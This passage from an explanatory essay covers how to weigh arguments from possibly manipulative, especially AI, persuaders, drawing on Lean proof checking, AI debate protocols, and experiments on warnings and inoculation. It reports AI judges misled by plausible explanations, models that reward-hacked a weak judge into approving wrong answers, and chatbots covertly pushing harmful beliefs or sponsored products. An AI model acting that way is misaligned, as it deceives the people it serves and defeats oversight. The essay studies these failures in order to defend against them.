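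Whether a model follows the written policy is a separate question, and easier to measure. OpenAI tested several of its models against the whole Spec, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. They respected the chain of command better than older models did, although some improvement was to be expected because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. These scores cover everything from honesty to the quality of the work, so they don't measure how well a model would resist someone who had weeks to look for an argument that would persuade it.

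## Arguments that can be checked without trusting their source

A persuader who spends weeks looking for a convincing argument gains little if the receiver accepts only claims that pass a reliable check. Computer scientists call a checking procedure sound, in a different sense from a "sound argument", if false claims rarely pass it, however skilled the sender is. A procedure that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so a good one is also complete, meaning that an honest sender can usually get a true claim accepted.

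A sound procedure limits how often even a sender's best message for a false claim can pass. Catching most errors is not enough, because a sender who writes enough drafts can find one whose error the reader misses. If no sender can get a false claim through more than 1% of the time, and true claims pass half the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 50 and raises a credence of 10% to about 85% or more. This minimum does not depend on the share of optimizers among senders, which strongly affected the earlier calculations.

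### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematical proofs come closest to being checkable without trusting their source. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to a program called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

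Lean separates writing a proof from checking it. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". A person or an AI system can write the proof by any method and for any reason, and the kernel checks each step. Users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean*. Mathematicians can therefore build on the work of people they have never met. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" that arises because nobody can personally verify every result.

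The method works even for proofs too long for anyone to read. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second without a break would take five months. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he writes that he would make no claims about the proof until he could see the code compile, and that his own computer ran out of memory. He got it to compile after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

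The kernel can have bugs, and a sender can search for them just as he can search for a reader's blind spots. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after someone reported the bug, according to a statement that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Developers have since fixed both. Such bugs do less lasting harm than a reader's blind spots, because anyone can rerun old proofs on the repaired program and see which ones fail.

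### What the checked statement says

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement its author wrote, but the reader still has to check that this is the statement she cares about. Xena gives an example in which someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem but makes the claim about all of Lean's natural numbers. These include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the claim. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. This would happen if the author required *a* to be both larger and smaller than *b*, a condition that no numbers meet.

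Some statements are hard to check because they depend on many definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a careless mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable if the only worry is honest error, but a dishonest author could choose definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

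On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, describing progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, so Lean could not catch the error.

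Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked a paper's main result because the paper came with Lean code would be wrong at least one time in eight.

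A correctly stated theorem may also have little relevance to the decision at hand. On September 8, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. An engineer deciding whether to trust a simulation of an aircraft wing still needs measurements to know how closely it matches real air in ordinary flight.

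### Questioning a stronger prover

A receiver can sometimes test a claim without reading a proof of it. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover she does not trust, and makes random choices that he cannot predict. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff laid the theory's foundations in a 1989 paper.

Suppose a man tells a color-blind woman that her two socks, which look identical to her, are different colors. She can test him as follows:

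1. She shows him the socks, one in each hand.
2. She puts them behind her back and secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps them.
3. She shows him the socks again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the colors differ, he can answer correctly every time. If the socks are identical, he can only guess, so his chance of getting all ten answers right is 1 in 1,024. Ten right answers would raise her confidence that the colors differ from 10% to over 99%, although she still cannot see any difference. His skill at arguing doesn't help him, because she considers only whether his answers are correct.

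Writing many drafts would not help him either, because she flips the coin before each answer and hides the result. But if he made the same false claim to 1,000 people, he would have a 62% chance of passing the ten-round test with at least one of them. With twenty rounds, that chance falls to 0.1%.

The test shows only that he can tell the socks apart. If one has a loose thread, he can pass even if they are the same color. She has to rule out such clues herself, just as a reader of a Lean proof has to check the statement.

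Other methods use the terms of interactive proofs but lack their guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents one in which AI models act as prover and verifier, but acknowledges that the method assumes an honest prover and that a strategic one can defeat it. AI models that judge answers are also easy to mislead. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models. Of the answers they labeled "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation, they accepted 36–39% when given a plausible explanation, but only 10% when given an empty one. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary ones, so even a sender who doesn't mean to deceive could mislead these judges.

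### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second expert helps the judge find the right questions. Supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because the liar has to defend every part of a false case while the opponent only has to find one part that fails and show it to the judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system says that one function gives a wrong result. The first traces the function step by step to defend it, and the second objects to a step that uses a software library. After a few more exchanges, they disagree only about which version of the library the program uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

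If the opponent can always say which half of a case contains an error, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of bits a judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, even for very complex problems. But the judge learns little from this narrowing if the opponent cannot find the error, as with the obfuscated arguments described earlier.

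### How debate performs in experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right about half the time. Experiments from 2022 to 2024 gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Early on, short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. In later experiments, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently more accurate than the judge answering alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from better checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that consultancy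 became less accurate as advisers became stronger, because judges agreed with them more often.

More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued either both sides of a claim or only one, and the judges could ask questions. Carro and colleagues used ten little-known developments in science and technology as topics and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each.

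| Experiment | Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
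| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. In the COVID-19 study, an adviser who was right persuaded 75% of people who started with the wrong answer, but one who was wrong persuaded 51% of those who started with the right one. Being persuaded was therefore weak evidence that the adviser was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Debate better protected people who were already right. Among judges with mainstream views, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

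These procedures are still far from sound. If a judge is equally accurate about true and false claims, a verdict that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and one that is right 58% of the time has a ratio of about 1.4. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy to 65% by combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence or similar measures of their judgment. When similar judges talked to one another, those in the minority who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened in more diverse groups.

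Judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to influence the judge. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The effect could be smaller in a real debate, where the opponent could point out the tactics, because the opponent's speeches in the study stayed the same. The researchers had also kept only manipulations that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, though a debater trained to win would select tactics in much the same way.

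Training can make this worse, because debaters learn which faulty arguments a particular judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its answers. It soon learned to get wrong answers approved, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. Adding a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that answers were wrong raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for longer. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%.

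However, this worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored length, so refuting a true answer became about as easy as refuting a false one. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain real errors. A long exchange may not be necessary, since Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

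### When neither side can find the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the partial remedy mentioned earlier, lets the opponent win without finding the flaw in the prover's argument. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. If the prover is right about the direction of the error, it scores points, and it scores more the larger the estimator's error. At the end, a person judges a claim simple enough to check.

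Suppose an argument's conclusion holds only if all ten of its subclaims are true, but exactly one is false and neither side can tell which. In the original form of debate, the opponent has to pick a subclaim to challenge and will miss the false one nine times in ten. The estimator can instead say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that the conclusion is false. The prover can only guess which subclaim is false, so she will usually pick a true one, where his estimate is off by just ten percentage points. If she breaks that subclaim into ten more in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. So the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot locate herself.

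The protection has conditions. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, and the power he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can have only a few. His guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if she knows whether each subclaim is true and her argument is stable, meaning small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. The theory also assumes the human answers the simplest questions correctly.

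*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. Its guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Suppose a debater claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 on her list do not. Her opponent has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one listed paper at random, and a 96% chance if he checks ten.

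If she lists only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and checking ten of them would find it only 20% of the time. The opponent may then object that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses. This rule blocks obfuscated arguments, but it also makes her lose when exactly 50 papers do support the conclusion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol for these problems can be substantially more efficient if it treats human judgment as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate has done.

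### Claims that remain out of reach

All these procedures rely on someone being able to answer the final question correctly. For many of the claims people argue about, nobody can.

Contested empirical questions are partly checkable. A debate can show that a study had 15 subjects or that a quotation is false. But the protocol of Li and colleagues requires everyone to agree beforehand on how to combine the evidence, such as by counting papers, and that is often what people disagree about. An archaeologist and a follower of Velikovsky would give different weights to pottery and ancient texts, and at the end of their debate the judge would have to choose the weights herself. If she chooses badly, repeating the debate won't help. The COVID-19 results are encouraging, but the researchers used claims that experts had already settled, because they needed to know which verdicts were right.

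Forecasts are harder to check because the receiver usually has to act before the outcome is known. Even the outcome may be only weak evidence of who was right. If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 60%, and it happens, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first is only 1.5. She can learn more from a long record of forecasts on similar questions, but no such record exists for the effects of an unprecedented policy or for events a century away.

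In ethics, a debater can point out that a principle has a consequence the judge would reject, but the judge may still have to decide whether preventing one death matters more than sparing a million people one day of pain each. There is no agreed test for such answers, so nobody can measure how often false moral claims pass a checking procedure, and without that measurement nobody can show that the procedure is sound.

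Most practical arguments combine claims that can be checked with claims that cannot. A financial adviser may present a flawless calculation that depends on a forecast of interest rates. If the client thinks the forecast is 60% likely to be right, the calculation gives her no reason to be more than 60% sure of a result that depends on that forecast. A persuader can make the checkable part long and impressive, hoping that confidence in it will carry over to the part that cannot be checked.

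## Procedures for engaging with a possibly manipulative argument

When nobody can check a claim directly, a receiver can still choose how she hears the argument for it, whom else she asks and how soon she acts. A persuader who knows about these precautions can plan around each one. They take anywhere from minutes to months, and the easiest is a warning.

### Labels, warnings and inoculation

Telling people only that an AI wrote a message has little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support rose by an average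 of 9.7 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone believed the AI label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found the same for conversations. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one, and 98% of people remembered the label. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive under an AI label.

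Warnings about the intent to persuade seem to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots trying to change their political views. Some first read a short notice saying that developers and users can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. The notice cut attitude change by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

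In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested warnings shown during a conversation. Their interface marks manipulative tactics in each reply, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explains what hidden aim they might serve. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly promoting a harmful belief. People moved 15.3 points toward that belief without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a difference of half a standard deviation. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their opinions after the conversation.

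Other warnings have failed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed warnings about flattering chatbots changed people's opinions of the chatbots but did not reliably reduce the chatbots' influence. In another experiment, people wrote about social issues using biased AI suggestions, and their views moved toward the AI's. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," the researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American, but "nothing helped". In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers who talked to a chatbot that promoted sponsored products chose one 55.5% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, despite a "Sponsored" label and a briefing.

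An older body of research may explain the difference. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined 17 comparisons of people who had or had not been warned before a persuasive message. Warnings reduced agreement by 0.38 standard deviations on average. In experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people, the reduction was 0.92 when the topic affected them soon and almost zero when it didn't. The reduction was 0.64 when people wrote down their thoughts before the message, and it disappeared when a task distracted them. Warnings apparently work by prompting people to argue back, which requires a motive and time to think. Someone choosing a product or accepting a suggested sentence may have neither.

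People who argue back may also resist sound arguments, and none of these experiments compared true claims with false ones. If a persuader moves people 12 points toward truths and 12 toward falsehoods, a warning that halves both effects leaves the likelihood ratio at 1. Like a general discount, the warning protects people from false claims but also makes them less responsive to true ones.

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation, which exposes people to weak versions of an argument to help them resist stronger ones, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. A 2010 meta-analysis put the effect of inoculation and warnings at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the meta-analysis also found some protection against arguments that the training had not covered. In one field experiment, roughly 5.4 million YouTube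 users saw 90-second videos about manipulation through emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. The chatbots in recent experiments, however, persuaded people mostly by giving them many facts. An optimizer can also avoid the tactics that the public has learned to recognize.

It is also unclear how long these effects last. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions only in the same session as the conversation, as did Smith and colleagues. Wood and Quinn found only one older experiment on warnings with usable measurements taken two weeks later.

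### When the doubt fades before the argument

A receiver who discounts an argument has to keep remembering why. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The film's effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland called this the sleeper effect, and suggested that the soldiers first discounted the film because of its source, then forgot the source but not the message. He later found that people could often still name a doubtful source when asked, so he proposed instead that they stop connecting it with the message. A third explanation is that the doubt fades faster than the message.

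The sleeper effect, in which agreement with a distrusted message grows over time, is real but usually small. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data on people who had a reason to distrust a message. Their agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time, no more than among people who had seen no message. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21. The sleeper effect was clear, at 0.25, when people who were able and motivated to think about the message learned of its doubtful source only after reading it. An official who studies a report carefully and then discovers who paid for it fits this description.

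Not hearing a message at all can be safer than hearing it and discounting it. The proof that listening cannot hurt assumes that the receiver remembers where her evidence came from. If she correctly gives an argument no weight but later stops discounting it, she ends up believing something for no good reason. She may also discount it too little from the start. Kumkale and Albarracín found that people with a reason to distrust a message still agreed with it more than people who had never seen it, by 0.19 standard deviations immediately and 0.30 later.

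The case for refusing to read an argument is weaker when the reader can keep records. She can identify the sender before reading, and write the source and how much she discounts the argument at the top of her notes. In a 1953 experiment included in the meta-analysis, agreement fell by 0.21 when researchers reminded people of the doubtful source before asking for their opinions again, and rose by 0.11 when they did not. Either change could have been due to chance. Refusing makes most sense when she knows the sender is an optimizer, cannot judge the subject, and has other ways to learn about it.

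### Keeping the argument away from the decision

Someone who does listen to the argument can try to put off believing it while she examines it, and put off acting on it even if she comes to believe it. Actions are easier to control than beliefs. The experiment on flattering chatbots suggests that people can think worse of an adviser and still follow it, so privately resolving to listen without being persuaded may achieve little. An organization can do better by dividing the work. One person reads the argument and lists its factual claims, and another, who never sees the original prose, decides what to do about them. A persuader can respond by focusing on the reader, so that the list contains his best points. To make this harder, the organization can use a different reader each time, or two readers who do not confer.

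A waiting period before any irreversible step protects her from the immediate force of a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again months later, most of AI's effect on their policy opinions had faded. If the effect faded at a constant rate, half of it would be gone after two to four months, but less than a tenth after a week. People tend to forget fastest at first, so a week's pause may remove more than that, though still less than a pause of months. The effect of sound arguments fades too, so she should use the time to gather evidence and reread her notes before deciding. The persuader may respond by setting a deadline or calling repeatedly. She can refuse further contact while she waits, and be suspicious of any deadline that only he can confirm.

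The receiver can also limit how fast and how much the persuader argues. She might accept a single page with five claims, and one reply a day. That gives her time to look up each claim and think of objections, and warnings work best when people have that time. But the limits that erased AI's lead over the coached debaters only reduced its effect from about 14 points to about 10. The persuader can also spend the day choosing the most effective page from thousands of drafts. And the limit does more damage to a sound argument that needs fifty pages than to a slogan.

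None of these procedures detects a persuader who changes her mind slowly. To guard against that, she writes down her credence and her reasons before the first conversation, and every month she compares her current view with that page rather than with last month's view. If twenty conversations each move her by two percentage points, the comparison will show a change of forty, and she can ask whether everything she has learned justifies it. Applying her discount once to the total change also protects her against a persuader who splits a case into small steps. The persuader's best response is to convince her that she was naive when she wrote the page. Someone else should therefore keep it and decide whether her explanation for the change is good enough.

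### Getting evidence the persuader did not choose

Before reading the argument, or at least before investigating it, the receiver can write down what would change her mind, in which direction and by how much. This guards against persuaders who fit their story to the facts afterwards, and against her own tendency to explain away whatever she dislikes. If she can think of nothing that would change her mind, she has learned that she is being dogmatic. So far, the support for this procedure comes mostly from the theoretical models described earlier. If the persuader learns what she is looking for, he will supply it, so she should keep quiet about anything he could satisfy with more writing. She can safely publish a demand for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a new trial run by somebody else, and may get better evidence by doing so.

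The receiver can also ask an AI persuader to argue the opposite case, a test that human advocates seldom allow. If the second argument is just as convincing, she has direct evidence that the system can convince her of falsehoods on this subject, because one of the two conclusions is wrong. Standard GPT-4o, which promoted and debunked conspiracy theories about equally well, would have failed this test. A system with an agenda could deliberately argue the other side badly to make its first case look stronger than it is. She should therefore ask in a new conversation that doesn't reveal which case she has already seen, and also ask a system from another company. Even if only one side is convincing, that is weak evidence for it, because the systems may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

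The recipient of an argument can consult people whom the sender has not reached, since they may have different blind spots and may know facts that he left out. If she forwards the argument to them, he has reached them too, so it is better to ask some of them the question without the argument and show the argument only to others. They should answer separately. She should also ask who has paid for their research, and choose some advisers whom the sender could not have predicted.

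### Acts to rule out in advance

All these procedures end with the receiver making a judgment, which a good enough persuader might also corrupt. Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* proposes, in deliberately odd wording, that people should have some rules against acting "even if it's the right thing to do". He argues that someone who concludes that she ought to murder an innocent person who has helped her is far more likely to be mistaken than right.

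A fixed rule against a terrible act becomes more valuable as persuaders improve. The arithmetic is the same as in testing for a rare disease. Suppose that the act is justified in one situation in 100,000, and that a person always recognizes such a situation but also mistakes one in 1,000 other situations for one. When she concludes that she should do it, she is right only about 1% of the time. If a persuader can raise her error rate to one in ten, she is right about 0.01% of the time.

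Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect such mistakes. Human brains are "corrupted hardware", prone to conclude that the greater good requires whatever benefits their owner. And some kinds of act, such as self-deception, occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the person had not imagined. He argues that she cannot rely on including both dangers in her calculation and then doing whatever comes out best, because the reasoning she uses to correct her reasoning may also be corrupted. His example is an unfinished AI system with a rule to shut down if it ever decides that it should deceive its programmers. The shutdown has to be automatic, because a system with faulty goals would probably calculate that shutting down was a mistake.

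LessWrong's *ethical injunction* page adds that some chances to break a rule exist only because people expect the rule to hold. A murderer confesses to a priest because he trusts the priest not to testify. If priests made exceptions for murder, murderers would stop confessing, and priests would have nothing to testify about. Exceptions have the opposite effect in persuasion, because an official known to make them for sufficiently good arguments will attract people who specialize in producing such arguments.

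Rules have drawbacks. Yudkowsky himself describes the Norwegian saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* in the Second World War to keep heavy water from the German nuclear program. A watchman had helped them, and they did not warn him. Eighteen people died, and Yudkowsky "can't say a word against it". He doubts that any rule should bind in every conceivable state of knowledge. A persuader can also redescribe a forbidden act, divide it into permitted steps, or arrange matters so that doing nothing causes the harm he wants. Rules therefore work best when they are few, name concrete acts and leave a safe alternative, such as stopping and telling someone. They suit acts like secretly evading oversight better than questions of policy, where refusing every proposal also harms people.

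### An official and an unanswerable case

Suppose a developer sends a regional water official an AI-written case for draining a reserve reservoir and building houses on it. The case argues that the region's wells can supply enough water even in a drought. She finds nothing wrong with it, and every objection she raises gets a good answer within seconds. Nobody can restore the reservoir once the houses are built. She judges that draining it would do four times as much harm if the claim about the wells is false as it would do good if the claim is true. By the earlier formula, she should agree only if the claim is more than 80% likely to be true.

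She first writes down her credence of 20% and gives the page to a colleague. She asks the developer to send any further points in writing, once a week. She also notes that she would change her mind if two hydrologists agreed and a pumping test succeeded at the end of a dry summer. If the developer's system can produce a similar case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, this case raises her credence only to 21%.

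Next she has the same AI model argue for keeping the reservoir. She assumes the opposing case would be clearly weaker for half of true claims and a fifth of false ones. The opposing case is just as good, which lowers her credence to 14%. It also raises a question the developer had left out, whether the wells would recover after two dry years in a row, and she adds this to the pumping test.

She then asks two hydrologists with no connection to the developer whether the region needs the reservoir, without showing them his case. Each would say no for 75% of such reservoirs that are unnecessary and 25% of those that are needed. Both say no, which raises her credence to 60%. Finally, engineers pump the wells hard through the summer and watch how quickly they refill. Wells that are good enough pass this test 90% of the time, and others 9% of the time. If the hydrologists had disagreed, she would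 have saved the expense of the test, because even a pass could have raised her credence only to 62%.

| Step | Result | Credence afterwards | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a starting point | | 20% | An hour |
| Read the developer's case | No flaw found | 21% | A day |
| Ask for the opposite case | Equally convincing | 14% | A day |
| Ask two independent hydrologists | Both say the reservoir is unnecessary | 60% | Three weeks |
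| Test the wells | They pass | 94% | Four months |

She should now accept the case, almost entirely because of evidence that the developer did not select rather than the argument she could not answer. A longer argument, or a perfect reply to her last objection, would not have been a good reason to accept it. The calculation assumes that the hydrologists and the test make their mistakes independently. If the developer had secretly paid both hydrologists, their agreement would not have been evidence, and the successful test would have left her only 62% confident, which is too low to accept the case.

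The delay is about five months. If the region loses 1% of the benefit for each month it waits, it loses 5% in total. The larger loss comes from rejecting sound cases. Of 1,000 cases with a 14% probability of being right after the opposite argument, about 142 would be right. The remaining steps would lead her to accept 72 of those, along with 5 of the wrong ones, and to reject the other 70 sound cases. If each success counts as 1, less the delay, and each disaster as −4, she ends up nearly 50 ahead of an official who refuses every case. An official who accepts every case ends up almost 3,300 behind the one who refuses them all.

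Some decisions cannot wait five months. If the developer had argued that the dam was about to burst, she could have lowered the water and moved people out of the valley that day without approving the houses, since she could reverse both steps if an inspection found the dam safe. If he had ended by advising her to skip the council's public vote because publicity would drive up land prices, a rule against making permanent decisions in secret would have required her to stop, however good his reason sounded.
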